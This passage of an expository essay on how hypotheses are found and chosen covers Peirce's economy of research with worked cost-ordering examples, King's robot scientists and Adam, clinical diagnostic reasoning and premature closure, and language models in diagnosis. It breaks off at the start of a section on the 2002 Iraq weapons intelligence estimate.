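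Scientists may choose from a short list of sensible hypotheses, but Jantzen argues that hitting on the right list by luck would be just as miraculous as guessing the right hypothesis outright. In his view, most of the infinitely many possibilities must be ruled out before a random choice from the rest has a fair chance of working. If general rules produce the short list, such as preferring simple hypotheses that agree with established theories, those rules are the logic of discovery.

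Like Peirce's argument for a guessing instinct, this one depends on how often scientists guess right, which is hard to know. The share of zero also depends on counting all ranges equally, which is not the only way to count them. Still, Jantzen is right that blind choice cannot explain much of science. It is less clear that general rules explain the rest. Pauli knew that energy was conserved in every other process physicists had studied, and that some particles are hard to detect. Physicists had learned such things gradually, often by being wrong. Jantzen answers that if the constraints differ from one problem to the next, finding them is as hard as finding the hypothesis. But scientists don't have to find them all at once, since most of the constraints on each problem carry over from earlier ones.

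His conclusion is also weaker than it seems. If a computer could in principle do whatever scientists' brains do, then their way of finding hypotheses is computable. But we still would not know what the procedure is, or whether anyone could write it down in a form that helps another scientist.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Neural networks learn to predict from large amounts of data without anyone choosing a formula. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also found the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very well.

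Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find the rule behind the network's answers, the researchers used symbolic regression, a modern relative of BACON that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The formula it found did not resemble Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a comparison model that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the failure.

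The experiment concerns one fairly small network, and the test was demanding because predicting positions does not require a concept of force. Astronomers made good predictions for centuries without one. But the experiment shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned the underlying law. Even if it has, the law exists only as a pattern among millions of adjustable numbers. To turn that pattern into a hypothesis people can read and test, someone still has to search for a formula and decide which variables it may contain.

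## Peirce's economy of research and the robot scientist Adam

A search for hypotheses often produces more than anyone has the time or money to test. Peirce knew this problem from his work at the United States Coast Survey, where part of his job was to measure gravity by timing a swinging pendulum. He spent 32 years there, according to *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce* (Mukhopadhyay, 2021).

In the 1870s, two measurements of gravity at Berlin disagreed. General Baeyer of the Prussian survey suspected that a pendulum hung from a tripod rocks the tripod, which changes the timing. Peirce had just received a tripod of this type, and in Geneva in 1875 he roughly measured how much it bent. The bending was enough to explain the disagreement. At the meeting where Peirce reported this, one expert called the worry unfounded, and the tripod's designer called serious bending improbable but offered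 no calculation. Peirce later swung the same pendulum on the tripod and on a support seven times as stiff, and the difference in timing agreed with his theory. He tells the story in *Science and Philosophy*, the seventh volume of his *Collected Papers*. The first measurement took little work, so it was worth making even though the experts thought the hypothesis unlikely.

### When to stop measuring

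Peirce's *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* appeared in 1879. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) reads it as an economic model of how to choose research projects and thinks a case can be made that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

Peirce asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. His answer was to look at the next small improvement in each line of work and calculate what he called its economic urgency:

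urgency = benefit of a small reduction in error / cost of that reduction.

The most urgent work comes first. It becomes less urgent as the error shrinks, and once it is only as urgent as the next piece of work, the two should proceed together. When the money runs out, the last dollar spent on each line of work should have bought the same benefit. Otherwise, moving a dollar from where it bought less to where it bought more would have been an improvement.

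For measurements, Peirce could say how fast urgency falls. Let r be the probable error, the size of error that a result is as likely to exceed as not. Averaging more observations reduces random errors only slowly, so halving r takes four times as many observations. Combining this with an estimate of how much effort a more accurate result would save, he got

urgency = (h/k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²),

where h reflects the value of the answer, k the cost of the work, and a is a constant. Urgency is roughly proportional to r³ when the error is large and to r⁴ when it is small. Halving the error therefore divides the urgency by between 8 and 16, while halving the cost only doubles it. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question matters much more than the cost of investigating it.

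Peirce applied his theory of the economy of research to a pendulum that can swing from either end. If certain disturbances are absent, each position should get observation time in proportion to the distance between the support and the center of mass. A position where that distance is three times as great as in the other should get three quarters of the time. Peirce noted that this assumes the investigator wants the truth, and that the economics are entirely different for someone who wants personal distinction. He later described the laws of this subject as "mere general tendencies" with frequent exceptions.

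### Which hypothesis to test first

The formula applies to someone who already knows what to measure. Investigating a hypothesis is riskier because the hypothesis may be false. In a 1901 passage, reprinted as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce wrote that getting rid of a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives. That year he also wrote that researchers should choose which hypothesis to test first by considering its cost, its value and its effect on other projects.

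Peirce meant the cost of testing a hypothesis. He recommended running tests that need few resources early, even for hypotheses that are barely admissible, because this reduces the number left to consider. Scholars deciphering cuneiform, for example, had gained a great deal by quickly refuting one or two hypotheses that nobody thought likely. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said that a hypothesis testable in two or three days should be tested before one that needs a month, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less".

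Peirce used "value" to mean whatever leads us to expect that a hypothesis is true, including the guessing instinct and known facts that make the hypothesis objectively probable. But he called mere likelihoods "treacherous guides", since they often measure only how well a hypothesis agrees with what we already believe.

A hypothesis affects other projects mainly by failing, as most do, so Peirce wanted failures to be useful. He named three qualities that help:

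- Caution means splitting a hypothesis into its smallest parts and testing one at a time. Peirce's model was the game of twenty questions, in which twenty halvings can pick out one object among 1,048,576. He thought this was more than the number of objects that all educated people know. He believed that physicists could have saved half a century on the theory of light by asking first whether a ray is the same all along its length, and then whether it is the same on all sides.
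- Breadth means preferring an explanation that may also apply elsewhere. Physicists first proposed that gases consist of moving particles to explain how pressure depends on volume, and the idea attracted little attention until they saw that it could explain much more.
- Incomplexity means starting with something simple, even if it is probably wrong. Someone who suspects that y = a + bx² might still try y = cx first, because the errors it leaves are easier to interpret. Peirce compared this to a billiards shot that leaves the balls well placed for the next one.

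These qualities can conflict. A broad hypothesis makes more claims than a narrow one, so it is harder to test one piece at a time. Peirce said that one consideration has to be balanced against another, but he skipped the general principles for doing so, saying they would delay him.

### A worked example

Cost and probability, at least, can be combined exactly in simple cases. Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses is true and that each has a conclusive test.

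| Hypothesis | Probability | Cost of test | Probability / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

An investigator who begins with the likeliest hypothesis always pays 10 for A. Half the time A is false and B costs another 2, and one time in five B is false as well and C costs another 1. The expected cost is

10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.2.

Testing in the order C, B, A costs

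1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6.

The best order is always from the highest ratio of probability to cost to the lowest. The reason can be seen by comparing the two possible orders of any two consecutive tests, such as A and B. Testing B first saves the cost of A whenever B is true, which saves 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. Testing A first saves the cost of B whenever A is true, which saves 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. Comparing these products is the same as comparing the ratios in the table.

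The expected cost is 7.6 if the investigator accepts a hypothesis only after it has passed its own test. If exactly one of the three is true, A's test is unnecessary once C and B have failed, because A must then be true. Skipping that test lowers the expected cost to 2.6.

That shortcut depends on the list being complete. Suppose the catch-all hypothesis has a probability of 0.2, and A, B and C shrink in proportion to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The best order stays the same, but the expected cost rises to

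1 + 0.84 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.68,

and one time in five the investigator pays for all three tests and still has no answer. The shortcut is no longer safe either. After C and B fail, the probability of A is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so accepting it untested would be a mistake one time in three.

An investigator can also pay to search for new hypotheses. Suppose a search costs 2 and, if the truth is not on the list, has an even chance of finding and confirming it. The search's overall probability of success is 0.1, so its ratio is 0.05, while A's ratio has fallen to 0.04. The investigator should therefore search before testing A, even though A is the most probable hypothesis on the list.

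### What makes a hypothesis worth pursuing

Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes a hypothesis worth pursuing. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems, but may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster. This explains why people worked on Galileo's physics when Aristotle's still had far more successes. But a new hypothesis has no rate of progress yet, so Laudan's rule cannot help scientists decide whether to start working on it, and the rule also ignores cost.

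Daniel McKaughan (2008) reads abduction as choosing which hypothesis to test, and he finds a rule for that choice in Peirce. Peirce's advice to test a hypothesis that can be checked quickly before a likelier one fits this reading very well. The reading fits less well with the importance Peirce gave to instinct, which he called the "sheet-anchor of science" in the same discussion of economy. Ranking hypotheses by how economical they are to test would not help if the list were full of irrelevant ones.

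Rune Nyrup (2015) uses Peirce's economics to defend a modest version of inference to the best explanation. Critics ask why a hypothesis should be more probable just because it would explain a lot. Nyrup's answer is that explanatory power is first of all a reason to pursue a hypothesis, and he treats pursuit as a decision under uncertainty. A hypothesis that would explain a great deal is one whose truth would be valuable to know. In a simple version of such a calculation, the value of pursuing a hypothesis is

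p × G + (1 − p) × L − C,

where p is its probability, G is the gain if it is true, L is what we would learn from its failure, and C is the cost. Let L be 1 and C be 2. A bold hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 and a gain of 100 then scores 3.95, and a safe one with a probability of 0.6 and a gain of 4 scores 0.8. But if the gain from the bold hypothesis is really 20, its score falls just below zero.

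The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers for an untested idea, and Peirce himself supplied a good example. He thought that additions to knowledge usually become less valuable as a subject matures, but that a small one is occasionally very valuable, like Lord Rayleigh's more accurate measurement of the density of nitrogen. That measurement led to the discovery of argon, which nobody could have included in a calculation beforehand.

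The objection is strong against G but much weaker against the order of tests, since a ranking can be right even when the numbers behind it are rough. In the example with three hypotheses and no catch-all, A should go first only if it is at least five times as probable as B and ten times as probable as C, which requires a probability of at least 0.77. Anyone sure that A's probability is lower than this knows not to start with A, even without a more exact estimate. Costs often differ by a factor of ten or more, and people can usually estimate them better than probabilities. This supports Peirce's advice to do the cheap tests first, but it doesn't justify precise scores for whole research programs.

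### Abduction as a computation

Estimates are easier to get when a program generates the hypotheses from a fixed vocabulary and every experiment has a price. Both were true of the first robot scientist, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth in Wales and its collaborators described in 2004. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot scientist as "a coupled system of AI and laboratory robotics".

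The robot used a definition of abduction from logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which a computer draws conclusions. Given a background theory B and an observation O that B does not already entail, the task is to find a hypothesis H such that

B and H together entail O,

without H contradicting B. The programmer also specifies what kinds of statement may serve as H, since otherwise H could simply repeat O. The definition is close to Peirce's schema, with "a matter of course" replaced by logical entailment. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give a simple example. The background theory contains the rule that a cell can grow only if it can make tryptophan, one of the amino acids. The observation is that a cell does not grow. The hypothesis that it cannot make tryptophan, together with the rule, entails the observation.

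Yeast makes amino acids in a series of chemical steps, each with its own enzyme. The researchers knew the steps, and the robot's hypotheses were about which gene encodes which enzyme. The robot tested them with strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. If such a strain cannot grow, adding a compound that the missing enzyme would have helped to make may restore growth. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) illustrates this with a strain that lacks the gene YPR060C.

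| Compound added | Does the strain grow? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Chorismate | No |
| Prephenate | Yes |
| Phenylpyruvate | No |

Yeast turns some of its chorismate into prephenate, from which it makes two amino acids, and some into anthranilate, from which it makes tryptophan. If YPR060C encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate, adding prephenate would restore growth but adding chorismate would not. Phenylpyruvate would also fail, because it leads to only one of the two missing amino acids. This hypothesis entails all four results. The prephenate experiment alone distinguishes it from the hypothesis that the gene encodes the enzyme for the step to anthranilate, because the strain would then lack tryptophan and would not grow even with prephenate.

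### Choosing experiments by expected cost

An experiment like this can rule out several hypotheses at once, as a good question does in Peirce's game, so ranking hypotheses by probability over cost is no longer enough. King and colleagues had the robot look for the experiment with the lowest expected cost, counting everything it would have to do afterward:

expected cost = C + p × (expected cost after a positive result) + (1 − p) × (expected cost after a negative result).

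C is the price of the experiment. The program calculates p, the probability of a positive result, by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict one. Finding the exact minimum would take far too long because it means considering every possible sequence of experiments. The program instead multiplies the average price of the remaining experiments by an estimate of how many it will need. For a hypothesis of probability q, that estimate is the base-2 logarithm of 1/q, rounded up, which is roughly the number of halvings needed to single it out.

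Suppose four equally probable hypotheses remain and later experiments cost 100 on average. One experiment costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. Another costs 30 and splits them into two pairs. The cheaper experiment has a one in four chance of ending the search. Otherwise three hypotheses remain, and the program estimates that it will need two more experiments, so the expected total cost is 10 + 0.75 × 2 × 100 = 160. The more expensive experiment always leaves two hypotheses, which take one more experiment to separate, so the expected total is 30 + 100 = 130. The program therefore chooses the more expensive experiment.

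The group tested this method on a well-understood part of yeast chemistry. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* gives the details. The robot had eight strains and nine compounds, with relative prices from 10 to 9,375. It could add one or two compounds at a time, which made 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the group limited the robot to five rounds over ten days.

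In the 2004 results, choosing experiments by expected cost cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as picking at random. The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds, because one compound cost almost fifteen times as much as the next most expensive and a fifth of the experiments used it. Someone who picked five different experiments on a strain at random would have about a 69 percent chance of buying that compound at least once. The threefold saving is better evidence that the method works, although in the group's earlier computer simulations, always picking the cheapest experiment had cost less.

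The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The robot needed about as many rounds as the best of them to reach a given accuracy. In Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004), King called the problems "relatively simple". People still had to carry the plates of yeast to and from the incubator, but they did not design the experiments or interpret the results.

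### Adam and the orphan enzymes

The first robot had only rediscovered what biologists knew. Its successor, Adam, was meant to find something new (King, Rowland and colleagues 2009, *The automation of science*). Adam worked on orphan enzymes, those that yeast seems to have although nobody knows which genes encode them. Its model of yeast chemistry covered about 1,200 genes and 800 compounds.

Generating hypotheses by logic alone was too slow for a model of this size, so Adam used a different method, described in the study's *Supporting Online Material*. Its software found the orphan reactions that yeast should need for growth, looked up genes in other organisms that encode the type of enzyme each reaction requires, and searched the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. Yeast has about 6,000 genes and the study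 covered 13 enzymes, so there were about 78,000 possible pairings. The procedure led to 20 hypotheses. Unlike DENDRAL's generator, it could not guarantee that the right answer was among them, because a gene of unrelated ancestry can encode an enzyme that catalyzes the same reaction.

Adam also chose its experiments differently. For each gene, it tested the available compounds that lay within two reactions of the enzyme, and repeated each combination 24 times. The study's published methods include no calculation of expected cost. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, and there is less to gain from choosing tests carefully when they are that easy to run. King's group did have Adam repeat the 2004 task, this time without people moving the plates, and it performed slightly better than the first robot.

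Of the 20 hypotheses, 12 had no earlier evidence and passed Adam's tests at the usual 5 percent significance level. Another six already had good support in published work that was missing from Adam's database. One was probably false, and the evidence for the last was too weak to count.

One enzyme in the study helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, and biologists had been unsure for fifty years which genes encode it. Adam started from a rat gene for the same type of enzyme, found three similar yeast genes, and got results consistent with all three encoding the enzyme. Human researchers then purified the three proteins and confirmed that each catalyses the reaction. The rule for ordering tests in the earlier example assumed that only one hypothesis could be true, but here all three were, so an investigator who stopped at the first success would have missed two of the genes.

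### How new the results were

For most of the 12 new hypotheses, "confirmed" means only that a strain without the gene grew differently when Adam added the relevant compounds. Direct tests on purified proteins covered only two of the 12. The lysine enzyme was not strictly an orphan, because one database already listed one of its three genes.

A more general criticism is that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way people set up the problem. King and colleagues trace this objection to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could only do what people knew how to order it to do. They accept that the new knowledge is modest but deny that it is trivial. They seem right, because before the experiments nobody could have said which yeast genes would pass the tests. But every hypothesis had the same form, that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme.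 This is selective abduction, since Adam chose from a space of hypotheses that its programmers had fixed in advance.

Adam's hypothesis that a gene called BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down an amino acid, was probably false. It correctly predicted that 11 compounds would affect a strain without BCY1, and chance was a very unlikely explanation. But other researchers had good evidence that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model did not include regulation, so the program could not have proposed this explanation however many experiments it ran.

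## Medical diagnosis: early hypotheses and premature closure

A physician, like Adam, mostly selects from known possibilities, since nearly every patient has a disease that somebody has already described. But the physician has to recall the candidates without a list, often while the patient is still talking.

### One patient, three diagnoses

*Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis* describes a patient who repeatedly coughed up blood. Chest images showed a pattern of fine lines and spots in the lungs. The doctors first suspected heart failure, which can make fluid collect in the lungs, and gave diuretics to remove it, but the pattern got worse. They then suspected pneumonia because of the patient's fever, cough and shortness of breath, and prescribed antibiotics. They finally reached the correct diagnosis, angiosarcoma of the lung, a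 rare cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. This one disease could explain the symptoms, the images and the pathology results.

Both early hypotheses were sensible, because heart failure and pneumonia are far more common than angiosarcoma. The first treatment also served as a test, since diuretics should have cleared the shadows if fluid had caused them. The case report criticizes the doctors for still assuming heart failure after the shadows didn't clear, and for treating pneumonia without considering the full range of alternatives. Readers can easily agree with this criticism because they already know the diagnosis.

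### How early the first hypotheses come

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University began watching doctors and students interview people trained to play patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) explains that the Michigan State group asked the doctors and students to think aloud, while the McMaster group showed them a videotape afterward and asked what they had been thinking. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) reported the Michigan State results. Both groups found that doctors form several hypotheses within a few minutes and then collect information to confirm or exclude them. Each hypothesis predicts further findings, so the doctor can use it to decide what to ask next.

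In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (1982), Barrows, Norman and colleagues checked whether this was also true of ordinary doctors. They picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 encounters with simulated patients, each presenting one of four problems. The physicians consistently formed several hypotheses early on, rather than first working through a routine set of questions. Those who thought of accurate hypotheses promptly were more likely to reach an accurate diagnosis.

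Later researchers measured how early doctors form hypotheses. Larry Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis from the main complaint alone in 78 percent of cases. Thierry Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* describes a doctor five months into her residency who read in a referral note that a man had stepped on something while swimming and that the pain was getting worse. She suspected that his foot was inflamed. When she examined it, she found no swelling, redness or heat, and the man could put weight on it, so she gave up the hypothesis.

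Recordings like these capture only what doctors can put into words, and a doctor who watches the tape afterward may supply reasons that played no part at the time. The educator Christine McGuire objected that a doctor who thinks of a diagnosis within moments is matching patterns rather than forming a hypothesis. Her objection is much like the complaint that Peirce's guesses were not inferences, but it matters less here because the resident used the idea of inflammation as a hypothesis when she checked for swelling and heat, regardless of how the idea arose.

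A link between early hypotheses and final diagnoses doesn't show that one affects the other, because an easy case makes a doctor more likely both to think of the right disease early and to get it right in the end. To test for an effect, researchers in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* gave a randomly chosen group of physicians a wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, at the start of a simulated emergency. Of the 23 physicians in this group, 15 reached the correct diagnosis and six ended with pulmonary embolism. Of the 21 physicians who weren't given the wrong diagnosis, 20 reached the correct one. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was already clear, which tends to exaggerate effects, but the result is still good evidence that a first hypothesis can change the final diagnosis.

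### Where the candidates come from

Many hypotheses come from recognition. Charlin (2000), in *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge*, describes a consultant who enters a room with one hypothesis in mind but suspects Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder that changes a person's appearance, as soon as he sees the patient. Psychologists disagree about whether he compares her with particular patients he remembers or with a general picture of the disease that he has built up. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, think the research supports both accounts.

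Recognition works without awareness of the earlier case, so it is fast but hard to check. In two experiments, doctors who had seen an example of a skin disease diagnosed similar examples more accurately. The same process misleads them when two diseases look alike. Henk Schmidt, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues had physicians study certain cases or read about a disease, and later gave them similar-looking cases with different diagnoses. The physicians tended to give the diagnosis they had encountered earlier.

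Doctors can also reason from causes. Someone who knows that a failing heart raises the pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs can work out that fluid may collect there, without having seen a case. Medical schools spend years teaching such mechanisms, yet experts mention them less than beginners do when explaining a diagnosis, apparently because they rarely need them. But Norman found that kidney specialists facing very difficult cases used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. Mechanisms also help people remember. In an experiment by Nicole Woods, people who had learned why a disease produces its symptoms kept their diagnostic accuracy after a delay, while people who had only memorized the symptoms got worse within a week.

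A third source is a list organized by organ or by type of cause. Students in *Clerkship Students' Use of Clinical Reasoning Concepts After a Pre-clinical Reasoning Course* describe thinking in "big buckets", such as infections, inflammation and cancers, and asking what could belong in each. One student calls such a scheme a starting place when they have only a symptom to go on. A student who applies it to shadows in the lungs will get to cancer as directly as to pneumonia. They may still not think of angiosarcoma, because they have to recall which diseases belong in each bucket.

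*Framework and Schema are False Synonyms* distinguishes frameworks, which are written down, from schemas, which each clinician builds from reading and memorable patients. A colleague can read a framework and notice that it omits cancers, but cannot check a schema this way because it is not written down.

According to Elstein and Schwarz, experienced doctors probably test hypotheses deliberately only when they find a case difficult. One study found that recognition and organized schemes were associated with accurate diagnoses more often than hypothesis testing was. But doctors may turn to hypothesis testing when recognition has already failed, so this finding does not show that hypothesis testing is a worse method.

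### What experience changes

Elstein and his contemporaries had hoped to find a skill of diagnostic reasoning that schools could teach, but students and experts went about diagnosis in much the same way. In Norman's summary, experts formed "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses". Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) compared people at stages from the start of medical school to practice. Only one of their measures of the reasoning process, a score for the content of people's hypotheses, was related to both level of education and how well people did.

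Success on one case also predicted little about success on another. The correlation was typically 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one case accounted for at most 9 percent of the variation in performance on another. A general skill should have produced a stronger correlation. Knowledge of particular diseases explains the result better, since somebody who knows a lot about kidneys may know little about skin.

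Georges Bordage found that more accurate diagnosticians also mentally translate what the patient tells them into contrasting terms, such as recurrent rather than acute, or large joints rather than small ones. This probably helps them think of the right diagnoses, because medical knowledge is organized by such terms. Michele Groves and colleagues found that family physicians gathered and interpreted data less accurately than residents but were more accurate overall, because they started from better hypotheses.

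Experience doesn't always help, however. Most studies find that practicing doctors' diagnostic accuracy declines slightly with age. Years of practice give doctors more cases to recall, but a doctor who never learns how a patient's illness turned out may remember the case with the wrong diagnosis.

### Stopping too soon or thinking of too little

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety had injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed what had contributed to each error. In seven cases they found no fault. In the other 93 they counted 548 factors, about six per case. Some were system failures, such as poor communication, and others were failures of thinking.

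| Contributing factors | Cases |
|---|---|
| Neither kind (no fault) | 7 |
| System only | 19 |
| Thinking only | 28 |
| Both | 46 |

The most common single cause of diagnostic error was premature closure, defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause.

The definition of premature closure seems to place the fault in stopping too soon, but it also fits a doctor who had thought of no alternatives. In both cases, the patient's record contains one diagnosis and no sign of another. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients admitted to Swiss hospitals in 2022 and found errors in 52 of them. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. That count doesn't show whether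 they would have thought of it if they had kept looking.

Experiments can show people stopping early. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest images and found that radiologists sometimes spotted one abnormality and then missed a second, even though they clearly knew what to look for. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, medical students diagnosed 12 written cases, some of which contained conspicuous but misleading findings. When these findings came at the beginning, the students made more mistakes and spent less time on each word, as if they had already decided. They did not speed up when the findings came at the end.

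Hindsight makes it even harder to classify real errors reliably. Laura Zwaan and colleagues gave specialists in diagnostic error descriptions of how a doctor had worked up a patient. Each case had two equally probable diagnoses. The specialists hardly agreed on which biases the doctor had shown, and they found twice as many when a test result showed that the doctor had chosen the wrong diagnosis, even though the doctor's reasoning was identical.

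Collections of errors are also weak evidence because they leave out the successes. Doctors usually stop once a diagnosis fits, and they are usually right. If they stopped this way in 70 percent of all consultations, finding that they had done so in 70 percent of errors would not show that stopping caused any of them. Zwaan and other colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing successive lung patients, whether or not anyone had made an error. They found no evidence that cognitive biases caused the errors, but did find signs of insufficient knowledge, which Graber's group had called uncommon. Premature closure is real, but counts based on past errors probably overstate how much harm it does.

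### Asking doctors to think again

Urging doctors to take more care mostly doesn't help when they settle on a diagnosis too soon. In *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment*, Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues (2013) asked 393 students, trainees and faculty either to give their first impression or to follow a directed search for alternatives. The two groups were about equally accurate. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to reconsider. The residents were more likely to return to the ones they had got wrong, so they had some sense of which ones were wrong, but they changed only 8 percent of their wrong diagnoses.

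Teaching people about cognitive biases has not helped either. Two trials with medical students and one with family medicine residents found no improvement in diagnosis. In another experiment, a checklist of general questions, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, made no significant difference, but a checklist of 25 diagnoses that could account for the case at hand improved accuracy.

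Mamede and Schmidt's method of deliberate reflection is more demanding than a warning. The doctor writes down the features of the case and marks those that do not fit the working diagnosis. The doctor then lists other possible diagnoses, checks each against the same features, and switches if one fits better. In one comparison, this helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Presumably, residents could already solve the simple cases without it, and students did not know enough to solve the complex ones. Reflection can help a doctor think of an overlooked disease, but only if the doctor has already learned about it.

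Some of the larger gains are also hard to attribute to reflection. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, the physicians received more information about the patient before they reconsidered, and the extra information alone could have improved their answers.

### A list before the first question

Programs that suggest diagnoses have existed for decades, but doctors normally consult them after forming their own opinion, if at all. In a trial of one such program, Isabel, junior doctors looked at its advice only about 2 percent of the time. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a list of suggested diagnoses works better if doctors see it before they start asking questions.

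In the study, 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet. For each patient, they first read some background and the complaint, which was chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. A control group then asked questions and gave a diagnosis. Before asking questions, the early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, which stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The list had 17 entries on average and always included the correct diagnosis. The late group asked questions and gave a diagnosis, and then saw which entries on the list their questions had not yet excluded.

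| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% | |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list therefore produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, with a margin of error from 9 to 146. It helped about as much with easy cases as with hard ones and didn't lengthen the consultation. Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that support should come early, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Although only the early list clearly did better than no list, the ranges for the two lists overlap a good deal. The late list was also shorter, so the two lists differed in more than timing.

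The early group still got 31 percent of cases wrong with the correct diagnosis in front of them. The list prevented only about one in six of the control group's errors. It should have prevented nearly all of them if those errors came only from failing to think of the disease, and if reading its name were enough to bring it to mind. Either thinking of the disease was seldom the main difficulty, or seeing a name on a list of about 17 is not the same as having a hypothesis. The second explanation deserves some weight. The resident with the referral note knew what to check because she knew what inflammation would look like. Reading the name of a disease helps in this way only if the reader knows the disease well.

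The list of suggested diagnoses may work simply by improving the first hypothesis for a few patients. It doesn't seem to make doctors more willing to change their minds. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who received suggestions changed their initial diagnosis in 15 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent without suggestions.

The GPs' cases also favored the list. In each, the correct diagnosis was less common than its main alternative, as when a patient had ovarian cancer but the symptoms suggested irritable bowel syndrome. Errors often occur in such cases, but in ordinary practice the common disease is usually the right answer. In that setting, a list that reminds doctors of less common diseases could lead to unnecessary tests, and this trial could not measure how often.

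### Language models

Large language models can produce a list of diagnoses from an ordinary written description. Researchers often test them on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and must decide how much of each case to reveal. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gave the models only the first physician's account, because a correct suggestion is most useful at that point.

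In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google compared twenty clinicians with a model trained for diagnosis on 302 published cases, with up to ten possible diagnoses listed per case. The model's list included the correct diagnosis 59 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for clinicians working from memory. Clinicians who could use search engines and standard medical references reached 44 percent, and those who could also consult the model reached 52 percent. Because this last group still did worse than the model alone, access to a good set of candidates was not enough, as with the GPs' list.

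Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft made the task more like a consultation. Their system started with a short summary and had to request each further finding or test. It correctly diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases, while a group of practicing physicians averaged 20 percent. But the physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other reference material, as they would with a puzzling patient, so the gap partly reflects a difference in recall. The cases are also a poor sample of medicine, since journals publish unusual cases that somebody eventually solved. A model that readily suggests rare diseases will do well on them but may do less well with patients who have common ones.

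## Iraq's weapons in 2002: hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts, unlike most doctors, study subjects who may want to mislead them. In October 2002, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, its intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, or National Intelligence Estimate. Its title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), already stated the conclusion. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also thought that Iraq, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators searched the country and found no such stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

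### What the estimate considered

A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, known as the WMD Commission, investigated the failure and reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq compares the agencies' judgments with what the Iraq Survey Group's investigators found after the war.

| Question | View of most agencies | Rival view in the estimate | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
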